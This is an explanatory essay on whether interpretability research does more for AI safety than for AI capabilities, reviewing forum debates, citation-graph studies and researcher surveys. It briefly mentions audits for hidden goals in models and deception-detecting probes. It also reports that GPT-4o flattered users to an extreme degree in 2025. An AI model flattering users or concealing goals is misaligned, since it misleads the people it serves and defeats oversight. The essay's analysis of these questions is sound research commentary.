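# Why there is little evidence on whether interpretability research helps AI safety more than AI capabilities

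## What would have to be measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying the computations and representations inside it. Language models need this kind of study because no programmer wrote their inner workings. Developers choose an architecture, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. Nobody can tell why the model gives a particular answer just by looking at those numbers.

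One of the field's best-known findings is the induction head. A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens and moves information between them through components called attention heads. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that some of these, the induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If page one of a document mentions a Mrs Okafor, and page nine gets as far as "Mrs", an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. This mechanism helps explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from the text in front of it without further training.

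Understanding a model's internals can make AI safer. It may let someone catch a goal that the model's answers do not reveal, and Anthropic analysed internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) during a safety audit of its model Claude. The same understanding can help people build more capable AI. For example, designers of rival architectures learned from induction heads what their own designs lacked. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, list both uses among the field's successes and note that some other researchers treat the performance gains as a "dual use" problem. People have argued about which effect is larger since at least 2023, but they have measured very little.

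### The quantity

For a given piece of interpretability research, let S be the safety benefit: the reduction in expected harm from AI that would not have happened without it. "Expected" means that each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability. Let C be the capability cost: the speed-up in AI capabilities that the research caused, converted into expected harm on the same scale. The quantity sought is

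N = S − C

and, before anything else, its sign. If N is above zero, the research left the world safer than it would otherwise have been.

S grows only when a developer uses an interpretability result, does something different because of it, and thereby prevents some harm. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a specific property from a model's activations, may detect deception almost perfectly in the laboratory and still add nothing to S if its readings never change what a developer does. Orgad and colleagues likewise define an "action" as a decision that people would not have taken without the interpretability result.

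S can also fall for reasons unrelated to capabilities. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2023 statement in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation by falsely claiming that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. The statement made no model more capable, but if the lobbying weakened a useful rule, that harm should be subtracted from S.

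C is easier to think about as a product, C = h × t, where t is the number of months by which the research brings forward more capable AI, and h is the expected harm from each month of earlier arrival. Treating h as constant is a simplification. Someone with enough access could in principle estimate t from records of how developers work, but there are no such records for estimating h.

An older proposal uses a ratio instead of a difference. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) asks safety researchers to measure how far a new method improves a safety metric, such as the detection of anomalous inputs, and how far it improves a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. A method that raises only the safety metric improves the "safety-capabilities ratio". This is a sensible check on a method applied to one model, but it has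 two weaknesses as a guide to N. A ratio favours small, harmless findings. A result with S = 1 and C = 0.1 has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of 0.9, while a result with S = 10 and C = 4 has a ratio of only 2.5 and a net benefit of 6. The check also covers only the experiment, although most of the worry about interpretability concerns what other people build after reading about it. For example, *Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced ways to read and steer concepts in a model's activations, includes a self-assessment of its balance between safety and capabilities. It says that general capabilities do not improve in any broad way, because the underlying model stays fixed and only has its behaviour "nudged". This describes the experiments fairly but leaves out what readers might do with the technique.

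### What a month of faster AI costs

Suppose a piece of research prevents 3 units of expected harm and brings capable AI forward by one month. The net harm prevented, N, is +1 if each month of acceleration adds 2 units of expected harm (h = 2), and −1 if it adds 4 (h = 4). The facts about who adopted the research, and when, are the same in both cases, so they can't determine on their own whether N is positive.

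People disagree about the sign of h, and about its size by far more than a factor of two. The AI safety company Conjecture holds, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should regard faster public progress towards general AI as "obviously bad". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted in *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023) that everyone will die if people build general AI before they understand what they are doing. One reader replied that delay is the antisocial choice, since it prolongs misery that a powerful technology could end. On that view h is negative, and faster AI counts as a benefit of interpretability. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, another forum post, reaches a similar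 conclusion for a different reason, which is that researchers cannot align a kind of system they do not yet understand, so work on capabilities may help them.

A further difficulty is that h depends on which capabilities speed up. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for accelerating the AI capabilities that improve human judgement, so that decision-makers can keep up with rapid change for longer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that the danger depends partly on whether offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them. An interpretability finding that made models better at explaining their reasoning to officials might have the same t as one that made them better at breaking into networks, but the opposite effect on harm.

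None of this has been settled. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* (Willison, 2026).

Pessimism about AI does not settle the sign either. A person who thinks catastrophe twice as likely as you do will tend to double both S, because there is more harm to prevent, and h, because there is more harm to hasten, which leaves the sign unchanged. The sign does change with beliefs about whether society would use an extra month to prepare or would merely wait. We can't learn that from adoption data. At best, we could use such data to estimate S and t, and so a break-even value for h, S / t. Readers should then judge the research beneficial if they believe a month of acceleration does less harm than this value, and harmful if they believe it does more.

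### What would have happened anyway

Both S and t compare the actual world with one in which the research did not happen. In that other world, somebody else usually makes the discovery later, so a finding's contribution is best thought of as a shift in time. Suppose a team publishes an analysis in January 2027 that lets developers train long-document models more cheaply, and another team would have published the same analysis in January 2028. The first publication brings capabilities forward by at most twelve months, because developers would have had the finding from January 2028 anyway. If a chip shortage keeps everyone from using it until July 2027, the shift is six months.

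Developing a safety tool early also makes a difference only until another team would have developed one, but it can prevent a lot of harm in that time. An auditing method that arrives a year early could do so if a developer would otherwise have released a model with a hidden goal during that year. If no such model appears until 2029, the early arrival prevents nothing, because the other team's method would have been ready by then. The lead is probably shorter for capability uses than for safety uses, because more people are looking for ways to improve models than for ways to audit them. That would raise N, but nobody has measured either lead.

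Instead of measurements, there are guesses by informed people. In the discussion under *Request*, a commenter considered whether tests of GPT-4's dangerous abilities by the group ARC Evals had inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue tasks by itself. Many other developers were already building similar programs, so the commenter put any acceleration at no more than a few weeks. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture calls this kind of argument, that capability work matters little if others will soon do the same, "dangerous". Its example is Paul Christiano's defence of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method he helped invent. He argued that other people would have become increasingly certain to develop it.

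### The dispute of 2023

Much of the public argument about N took place over a few months of 2023, largely on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supported interpretability and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares expected that a field that learned enough to matter for safety would first run into serious capability improvements, and would need to start working in private before it did. Soares wanted a network of researchers across organisations who would share results with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. The post gives no example of an interpretability result that had sped up progress in capabilities.

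Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, concluded that researchers should decide case by case. They recommended sharing work with high capability potential with a small trusted circle first and publishing the rest widely. They thought foundational insights were the riskiest, because these can change architectures and training methods, and that probing was safer. They described three ways in which interpretability might raise capabilities. It might directly produce a better model, though they knew of no attempt that had succeeded. It might inspire capability research, as in two papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Or its tools might speed up ordinary development by letting engineers see sooner what a model has learned, but they gave no example of this.

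The third position came from Dan Hendrycks (Dan H on the forums), co-author of the proposal for a safety-capabilities ratio. When a commenter under *Request* argued that successful interpretability tools are debugging tools and therefore speed up everything, Hendrycks asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that such research had decisively influenced, and wrote that the track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Hendrycks also argued elsewhere that transparency research had not affected general capabilities so far, and that this was evidence that it advanced safety selectively. Somebody answered the request for an example with Hyena Hierarchy, an architecture for long texts whose paper cites induction heads. It was almost certainly one of Hobbhahn and Chan's two.

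So the evidence on the capability side consisted of two papers. A reader of Soares's post had also seen only two, and said both came from the same laboratory. The evidence on the safety side was no better. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan published with their own, thought the field's impact on capabilities and alignment had so far been fairly small, mostly because "we aren't very good at it".

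Nanda's remark shows a weakness in Hendrycks's inference. The record would be nearly empty if interpretability selectively helped safety, but also if it were too immature to help with anything. Hobbhahn and Chan leaned towards immaturity, and expected a tool's effects on capabilities to grow in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. They also pointed out that a few findings account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications tell you little about a major one. For example, if one finding in a hundred has a large effect on capabilities, ten findings picked at random will include none of these about 90% of the time.

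There may also have been more evidence than Hendrycks supposed. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) cites work from 2013, ten years before Hendrycks asked for an example, in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing an image classifier's outputs to its inputs and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet model.

### Four tests for a source

Other kinds of evidence have become available since 2023, including citation counts, surveys and company statements. How useful each is for estimating N depends on the answers to four questions.

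1. Does it cover the relevant uses? A company that trains models faster thanks to an interpretability finding has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and some safety uses stay internal as well.
2. Does it tie those uses to interpretability? A citation may be a courtesy. Nor does a safety label prove a safety effect: *Safetywashing* (2024) observes that people often treat research from safety teams as safety-relevant by default.
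3. Does it establish what would have happened otherwise? This requires at least a rough estimate of how much later the same result, or an adequate substitute, would have appeared.
4. Does it put safety and capability effects on one scale? Nobody can subtract two points of benchmark accuracy from one hidden goal discovered in an audit.

The two induction-head papers are unusually good evidence on the second question, because their authors confirmed the influence, but they are poor evidence on the others. They are only the cases that somebody happened to notice in public. Nobody has estimated how long the designers would have taken without induction heads, and an architecture's speed doesn't measure the harm it causes.

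There is no reason to expect the gaps in the evidence to affect S and C equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that safety is harder to measure than capabilities. A benchmark registers a capability gain within hours, whereas an averted accident leaves no trace. That would make S look too small. Commercial secrecy makes C look too small because it hides capability uses.

### Where the field ends

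The second test also requires an agreed definition of interpretability, and there isn't one. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the question of how to define it still lacks a sufficiently thoughtful answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes six research orientations, including a "pragmatic" one suited to immediate safety interventions and a "developmental" one suited to explaining how capabilities emerge. These orientations could easily have opposite effects on N.

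The boundary matters most for the largest capability gains. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and McKernon, 2023) gives DeepMind's Chinchilla paper as an example of interpretability raising capabilities directly. Chinchilla is a study of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. DeepMind used the results to train a model that outperformed its competitors, and other developers could apply the same lesson. If Chinchilla counts as interpretability, C includes one of the more consequential efficiency gains in the history of language models. But the researchers trained many models and compared their prediction errors without explaining what happened inside any of them, so the usual definition of interpretability excludes the study and leaves that gain out of C.

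Whether attention analysis counts as interpretability is harder to decide. Potts includes the study of attention sinks (tokens that draw a large share of a model's attention but carry little content) and the research that led to better positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the text. Those better encodings helped make today's very long context windows possible. Potts concedes that much of this research was free-form, ad hoc analysis but argues that it is "still interpretability work". That is reasonable, since the research examined models' internal workings, and accepting it makes C much larger than an estimate based on two papers.

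Potts applies a stricter standard to safety work than to capability work. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. By Potts's account, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts cites the episode to show that interpretability still has no safety success story. But if free-form analysis counts when it improves attention, it is odd to exclude it when it explains sycophancy. One good reason to exclude it would be that nobody looked inside the model, but that standard would have to apply to capability work too, which would exclude Chinchilla.

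| What counts as interpretability | Capability effects included | Safety effects included |
|---|---|---|
| Only work presented as interpretability | Architectures that drew on induction heads | Analysis of activations in Anthropic's audit of Claude |
| Any study of a model's internals | Also attention-sink fixes and better positional encodings | Also any safety fix that relied on such study |
| Any analysis of how models work or behave | Also Chinchilla | Also behavioural safety testing and the diagnosis of GPT-4o's sycophancy |

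Someone who takes capability effects from the bottom row and safety effects from the top row will conclude that interpretability is harmful, while doing the reverse will make it look harmless. The middle row is the most defensible choice because it is based on what researchers did rather than what they called it. But it also makes the evidence harder to collect, since much of the attention research was never called interpretability and a search for that word will miss it.

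## Tracing citations from interpretability papers to later work

When researchers build on a published finding, they normally cite it. Citations are therefore the largest public record of where interpretability results have gone, and anyone can download them. If most of the papers that built on interpretability made models more capable and few made them safer, that would be some evidence about the sign of N. Tracing them takes five steps:

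1. Choose a set of interpretability papers, called the seeds.
2. Collect the later papers that cite them from a database.
3. Label each citing paper's field, to separate outside readers from interpretability researchers citing each other.
4. Classify why the authors made each citation, for example to give background or because they used a method.
5. Read a sample of the citing papers to see what they did with the seed.

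Choosing the seed papers is difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, tried keyword searches. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" was too broad because it also returned papers on mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of brain tumours. Adding "neural networks" excluded relevant papers that didn't use that phrase.

### A graph of 185,384 papers

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, identified interpretability papers by conference submission track instead of by keyword. They studied natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and started with all 9,248 papers published at its two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. Both conferences have had an "interpretability and analysis" track since 2020, which gave the researchers 477 papers from which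 to trace citations. They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, to collect everything that the 9,248 papers cited and everything that cited them. The resulting graph contained 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

Their definition of the field includes any paper that aims to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work internally. This is close to the broadest definition in the table above, since it includes studies that look only at behaviour.

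They had four main results:

- Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the field.
- Authors cite the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background.
- Among outside papers that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by a leading interpretability paper, over a third propose new methods.
- Of the 50 most cited outside papers, 28 are not highly influenced by any interpretability paper.

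Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability has had a great impact on NLP, although it has not driven the field's most influential models, methods and datasets. The relevance of their findings to whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities depends on how they produced each number.

### Who counts as an outsider

Only ACL and EMNLP papers came with a track. For the rest of the graph, Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract. It sorted papers into twelve categories with an F1 score of 0.61. F1 combines precision (the share of a classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. The researchers point out that many papers could have gone to several tracks. They also checked the interpretability label separately. The classifier was right on 78.1% of 105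 papers named by respondents to the study's questionnaire, and on 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the researchers annotated by hand.

The second figure overstates how well the classifier works, because most of the 556 papers came from outside the field and were easy to classify correctly. On the same papers, its precision was 1.0 but its recall was only 0.42, so every paper it labelled as interpretability belonged there, but it missed more than half of the interpretability papers. These misses inflate the share of citations that appear to come from outside the field, although Mosbach and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as conservative because the classifier finds too few interpretability papers. If 100 papers cited a seed and 50 of them were interpretability papers, a classifier with a recall of 0.42 would recognise 21 of the 50, and 79% of the citations would be counted as coming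 from outside.

The researchers repeated the count using only papers whose track they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 came from inside the field and 63% came from outside. This count is more reliable, and it supports their conclusion. The result is also fairly ordinary, since interpretability is near the middle of the tracks in how much it cites itself. Interpretability papers made up 11.2% of the references in papers on large language models, but only 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis (detecting opinions in text). So the work does reach people who build language models.

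### How popular the papers are

A few papers can collect most of a field's citations, which makes totals misleading. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used a measure that Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, introduced for comparing journals. The index for group A against group B is the probability that a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B:

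CSI(A, B) = P(citations of a > citations of b)

Suppose the papers in A have 2, 5 and 400 citations, and those in B have 3, 4 and 6. The paper from A has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so the index is 56%. It would still be 56% if the paper with 400 citations had only 7.

An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine-translation paper from the same year, and only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability. This lead is modest. In data on 16,000 journals, Milojević and colleagues found that a paper from one journal had about a 70% chance of being cited more than a paper from another when the first journal's impact factor, a measure of average citations, was double the second's. The chance passed 90% only when the ratio exceeded about six. If conference tracks behave like journals, interpretability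 papers averaged well under twice as many citations as machine-translation papers.

The index describes the typical paper well because one famous paper can't distort it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to N. If a few findings account for most of the effect on safety or capabilities, as Hobbhahn and Chan argued, it is more useful to study the paper with 400 citations than the typical one.

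Mosbach and colleagues also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest citation path between two other papers. Interpretability papers had the second-highest median of any track, after papers on large language models. Interpretability papers therefore connect different parts of NLP, but a paper can do that without changing how anyone builds a model.

### What the authors cited them for

Semantic Scholar uses automatic classifiers to attach two kinds of label to citations. The intent labels come from *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (Cohan, Ammar and colleagues, 2019), for which crowd workers sorted sentences from computer science and medical papers into three categories: background, use of a method, and comparison of results.

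A citation labelled "background" can refer to work that influenced the new paper. The intent labels therefore can't support quite so strong a reading as that of Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach. They describe the impact found in 2024 as "predominantly conceptual" and add that most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. An older set of NLP citations had separate categories for work that motivated the new paper (5% of citations) and work that the new paper extended (4%), but Cohan and colleagues decided that such categories could count as background. If engineers redesigned an architecture because of induction heads, and explained this in their introduction, the right label under this scheme could well be "background". The merged categories were rare, but they are among the most important for estimating S and C.

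Background citations are the norm, making up 58% of the examples that Cohan and colleagues collected. Interpretability papers do differ from the most cited NLP papers overall, which researchers cite mostly for their methods. This is expected, since many of those most cited papers introduced popular datasets and models.

The "highly influential" label is more useful. It goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), which called a citation important if the new paper used or extended the cited work, and incidental if it only mentioned the work as related or compared results with it. An expert labelled 465 citations between NLP papers and judged 14.6% of them important. The researchers then trained a classifier on clues such as how often the text mentions the cited paper, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we follow" appear nearby. For their search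 engine, they chose a setting that found 90% of the important citations with 65% precision. In 1,000 typical citations, 146 would be important, and the classifier would flag about 131 of those along with 71 incidental ones.

Later work has left some doubt about which clues are reliable. Pride and Knoth (2017), in *Incidental or influential?*, found the similarity between two papers' abstracts to be one of the best clues, whereas Valenzuela and colleagues had found it the least useful. Pride and Knoth confirmed that the number of mentions predicts influence, but a paper may mention a finding many times in order to refute it. The classifier also needs the full text of the citing paper, and *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, a Semantic Scholar help page, says that some influential papers go unmarked when the text is unavailable.

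It is also unclear how accurate the label is today. The 2015 setting would flag about 20% of citations. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024), a study of computer science, found that Semantic Scholar flagged somewhat fewer than 15%. Semantic Scholar may now use a stricter setting, or it may lack the full text of many papers.

### The papers that interpretability influenced

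Mosbach and colleagues took the ten most cited interpretability papers and gathered 456 outside papers that Semantic Scholar marked as highly influenced by at least one of them. The figure of over a third comes from two of the researchers, who coded each paper's themes from its title and abstract. Some of the new methods were techniques for in-context learning, and the papers that introduced them cited an analysis of the worked examples that people put in prompts. Others were ways of reducing bias, and the papers that introduced those cited datasets for measuring stereotypes.

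Mosbach and colleagues present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not influence improvements in modelling. The examples count against Hendrycks's view of the track record, although a new method for in-context learning may not be the kind of major advance Hendrycks asked for. The stereotype datasets are also doubtful examples of interpretability research, since they test only a model's behaviour.

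We can't tell whether a third is a large proportion. New methods were also a theme in 32% of the 50 most cited outside papers, but those papers are exceptional, which makes them a poor control group, and we don't have a better one.

If the influence label is right 65% of the time, about 160 of the 456 papers neither used nor extended the interpretability work. Roughly the same number of papers proposed new methods. The two groups may hardly overlap, but nobody has checked, and a title and abstract are rarely enough to tell whether a new method came from an interpretability finding or the paper only cited one.

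Of the 50 most cited outside papers, however, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues inferred that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. That inference seems hasty. Some of the 50 are old. HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step reasoning questions, dates from 2018, two years before the conferences had an interpretability track. And if the labels are right, the other 22 papers were highly influenced. These matter more than the 28, since a handful of major advances could account for most of C. Someone could read all 22 in a week or two and record how each one used interpretability research.

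### How often a citation reflects real influence

Authors know more about why they cited something than a classifier can infer from the text. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 9,380 researchers in 15 fields about 17,154 references in papers they had published in 2015. The respondents said that 54% of the references had influenced their research choices little or not at all. They reported a major influence for only 17.6%, meaning that the reference shaped a core part of the paper, such as its choice of theory or method, or motivated the whole project.

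Other studies have found similar numbers using different methods. For *Measuring academic influence* (2015), researchers also asked authors which of their references had influenced them. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citing, reports that 10.3% of the references in that study were influential. The definitions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but somewhere between one in ten and one in five citations seems to reflect substantial influence.

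Citations to highly cited papers are more likely to reflect major influence. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that a citation had a 6.2% chance of doing so if the cited paper had only one citation, 15.6% if it had 1,000 and 20.6% if it had 10,000. A simple citation count therefore understates how much more influential the most cited papers are, and the citation success index understates it even more.

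These figures may not fully apply to interpretability. None of the 15 fields was machine learning, although electrical engineering and linguistics are related to it. Only about 15% of the people invited finished the survey, and they were recalling decisions from about three years before. Respondents might also have wanted to look well read, so the researchers showed some of them how often others had cited the reference. This made no measurable difference to the influence they reported.

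The more important limitation for N is that a paper can influence a project without being necessary for it. A researcher may truthfully say that a paper motivated a project they would have started six months later anyway, after reading something else. Mosbach and colleagues did not estimate such delays either, and their citation graph doesn't show what researchers would have done without the papers they cited.

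### What the graph leaves out

The graph covers more than 185,000 papers but includes only citations to or from ACL or EMNLP papers. It therefore omits the link between Anthropic's induction-head research, which was published on the company's own website, and Hyena, the architecture from the 2023 dispute, which was presented at a machine-learning conference. That link is one of the few documented effects of interpretability on capabilities.

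Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They left out the large machine-learning conferences and posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work on AI safety) and company blogs. They argue that 477 seeds are enough to represent broader trends in NLP. That is fair for trends, but a sample that represents the typical paper well can still miss the few that determine the sign of N. The omission is no less important now, since *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey of the field, still cites Alignment Forum posts and a web article from the interpretability company Goodfire alongside conference papers.

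Engineers who apply a finding inside a company without writing a paper leave no citation. Others use an idea without crediting anyone because it has become common knowledge. One example, which Mosbach and colleagues mention, is the "residual stream", the running record that a language model's components read from and write to. Many people who use this concept have no reason to cite the work that introduced it. These omissions lower the estimates of both S and C, by unknown and probably different amounts.

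A larger problem is that Mosbach and colleagues measured impact on NLP research, which mixes safety with capability. They count a paper that uses an interpretability finding to reduce stereotyping the same way as one that uses a finding to improve reasoning. Sorting these papers into safety and capabilities afterwards would be difficult. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 19 of them on mechanistic interpretability, and still concluded that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary. Its example is RLHF, which began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. Sorting papers by who wrote them would not solve the problem, because people readily label the work of safety teams as safety research.

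Nobody seems to have extended the graph past 2023 or separated its safety citations from its capability citations. Orgad and colleagues relied on the 2024 results. The closest large study since then is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its main finding is that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. But it maps co-authorship, which doesn't show whether researchers use each other's findings.

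### A stronger design

A better study would start from a wider set of seeds, including web posts, and select them by whether the researchers examined a model's internals. It would include all of the most cited seeds and a random sample of the rest, because the most cited may account for most of the effect.

Each seed would then need a control paper on a similar subject, from the same year and the same kind of venue, that did not examine model internals. The two papers' authors should also be about equally prominent. MIT News' *How the ‘Matthew Effect’ helps some scientific papers gain popularity* describes a study of the life sciences in which high-status authorship by itself increased citations, and much of the best-known interpretability research comes from famous laboratories. The papers should not be matched on their final number of citations, because useful papers attract more citations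 and matching on them would remove part of the difference that the study is meant to find.

Next, two people would independently read the passages in which later papers cite each seed or control, with names and titles hidden where possible. They would record whether the later researchers used the work, extended it, were motivated by it or only mentioned it. Recording motivation separately would fix the main defect of the intent labels. They would also record whether the later work was meant to improve capabilities, safety, both or neither. Judging how a citation was used is feasible, since two experts in the study by Valenzuela and colleagues agreed on 93.9% of citations when sorting them into important and incidental. Agreement on purpose would probably be lower, and the proposed study should report how much its answer depends on the disputed cases.

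Tracing citations takes a lot of reading. If 15% of citations are important, coders must read about 670 passages to find 100 important ones. If 60 of those 100 served capabilities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%, which barely excludes an even split. Halving the interval's width would take about 2,700 passages. A language model could do a first pass if people checked a random sample of what it rejected as well as what it kept.

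Suppose the study found 18 capability uses and 12 safety uses per hundred interpretability papers, compared with 20 capability uses and 3 safety uses per hundred control papers. Safety would then account for a larger share of uses in interpretability than in comparable research, even though most uses of interpretability would still be for capabilities. This would be useful to a funder choosing between the two fields, but it would not show whether N is positive or negative. A single widely adopted architecture might do more harm than all twelve safety uses prevented, or one of those safety uses might prevent a disaster.

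The design would also miss companies' unpublished work and anything people use without credit. The controls show how later researchers used a similar paper, not what they would have done if a particular seed had never appeared. Publication dates could help a little with that. If a second team independently reported the same finding four months later, the first team's lead was probably short. If no second team ever did, the lead might have been long, or other researchers might have dropped the question once they saw it had been answered.

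## Asking researchers

Surveys could reveal uses of interpretability research that citation data miss, because engineers can report findings they used but didn't cite. Engineers can also say what their team would probably have done without those findings. But most people who have run surveys in this area were studying other questions.

### What NLP researchers said in 2024

Alongside their citation analysis, Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024. Of these, 61% did not work on interpretability. All but five respondents thought interpretability research was important. On a 1-to-5 agreement scale, most agreed that NLP's progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not that it would have been impossible.

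This is a counterfactual question, which is rare, but the answers don't quantify the effect. Somebody who thinks interpretability saved the field two weeks and somebody who thinks it saved two years can both answer 5. The researchers also left "progress" undefined to avoid imposing their own definition, so one respondent may have been thinking of benchmark scores and another of less biased models.

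The questions about particular areas of NLP are a little more informative. Of the five areas, respondents rated interpretability least important for large language model engineering, with 31% calling it unimportant and 47% somewhat important. 72% thought it very important for work on bias, and 63% for work on reasoning and factuality. Better reasoning is also a capability, so the 31% is not evidence that C is small.

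Respondents could also tick reasons why interpretability matters. The most popular were understanding what models can and can't do (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). "Developing safety mechanisms" was also on the list but not in the top four, so at most half of the respondents chose it. This doesn't show that interpretability helps capabilities more than safety, because people tick a reason when they hope the research will help, whether or not it has helped yet.

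The questionnaire does show that citations can miss a lot of influence. Among people outside the field, 60% said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed their mental picture of what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it had no influence on their work.

### Who answered

PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, which also included five full professors, 27 industry researchers, and only one person who worked in industry but wasn't a researcher. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern research more than industrial applications.

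The sample is especially weak on the people whose knowledge matters most for C. Respondents could choose "engineering for large LMs" as a research area, but it is missing from the published breakdown, which leaves out groups of fewer than ten. So probably fewer than ten respondents did the kind of engineering for which 31% thought interpretability unimportant. The sample has a similar problem for S. Twenty-one people said they worked on safety, but the form defined safety as security, privacy, misinformation and adversarial attacks, so someone who looks for hidden goals in models might not have chosen it.

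Respondents also chose to take part. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the questionnaire through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and offered no payment. People who find interpretability pointless had little reason to spend twelve minutes on the questionnaire. Because the invitation was open, nobody can calculate how many people saw and ignored it.

### Why people closer to the field were less impressed

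Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress in NLP than those who did not. So did those who read more work on interpretability than on other topics, and those who often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues found this surprising, since one might expect researchers to exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

Perhaps insiders know the work better and are right to be more critical. But they also read many ordinary interpretability papers, whereas outsiders may hear only of the few that became famous. The researchers who ran the survey suggest both explanations but can't distinguish between them, and they mention that the groups may also differ in experience or in what they count as progress. Self-selection could produce the pattern too, because interpretability researchers might answer such a questionnaire whatever their opinion of the field, while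 outsiders who answer it probably like the subject.

A new survey could separate these explanations by having insiders and outsiders rate the same papers, some famous and some chosen at random. If the two groups agreed about each paper, the 2024 gap would probably have come from differences in what they had read. If insiders still rated the famous papers lower than outsiders did, a difference in knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

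However, even a well-informed insider could estimate N poorly. Suppose that 99 papers have no effect on the pace of AI and one famous paper brings capabilities forward by 200 days. The average is then two days per paper, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to fund more such research. An insider who judges by typical papers will guess too low, and an outsider who has heard only of the famous paper will guess much too high.

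### What surveys of safety researchers ask

Safety researchers are better placed to judge S, and several surveys have asked them which research they favour. The directions that most excited the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) included mechanistic interpretability, governance research and "black box" evaluations, which test a model without looking inside it.

The most systematic attempt is that of O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, who divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 responded, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two qualities:

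- Importance: whether solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage).
- Tractability: whether another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. "Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning" ranked 12th and "validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th, both with a score of 17.5. Developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internals form during training, ranked 50th with 12.3.

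These ranks could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of mechanistic understanding, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3, the area would have fallen from 12th to 27th. The definition of importance also assumes that the research succeeds and that developers use it, which are two of the main uncertainties about S.

A more serious problem for comparing safety benefits with capability gains is that respondents were not asked to score how much each area might speed up capabilities. The area rated most promising was forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow. One respondent worried in a free-text comment that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset its safety benefits, but the scoring system had no way to record this concern.

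Other surveys address the effect on capabilities indirectly. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report the views of about 125 alignment researchers. Most disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This suggests that most would accept some capability gains from alignment research, but it doesn't show how large they think those gains are. The researchers also mispredicted their colleagues' views, so a researcher's impression of what the field thinks is not a good substitute for a survey.

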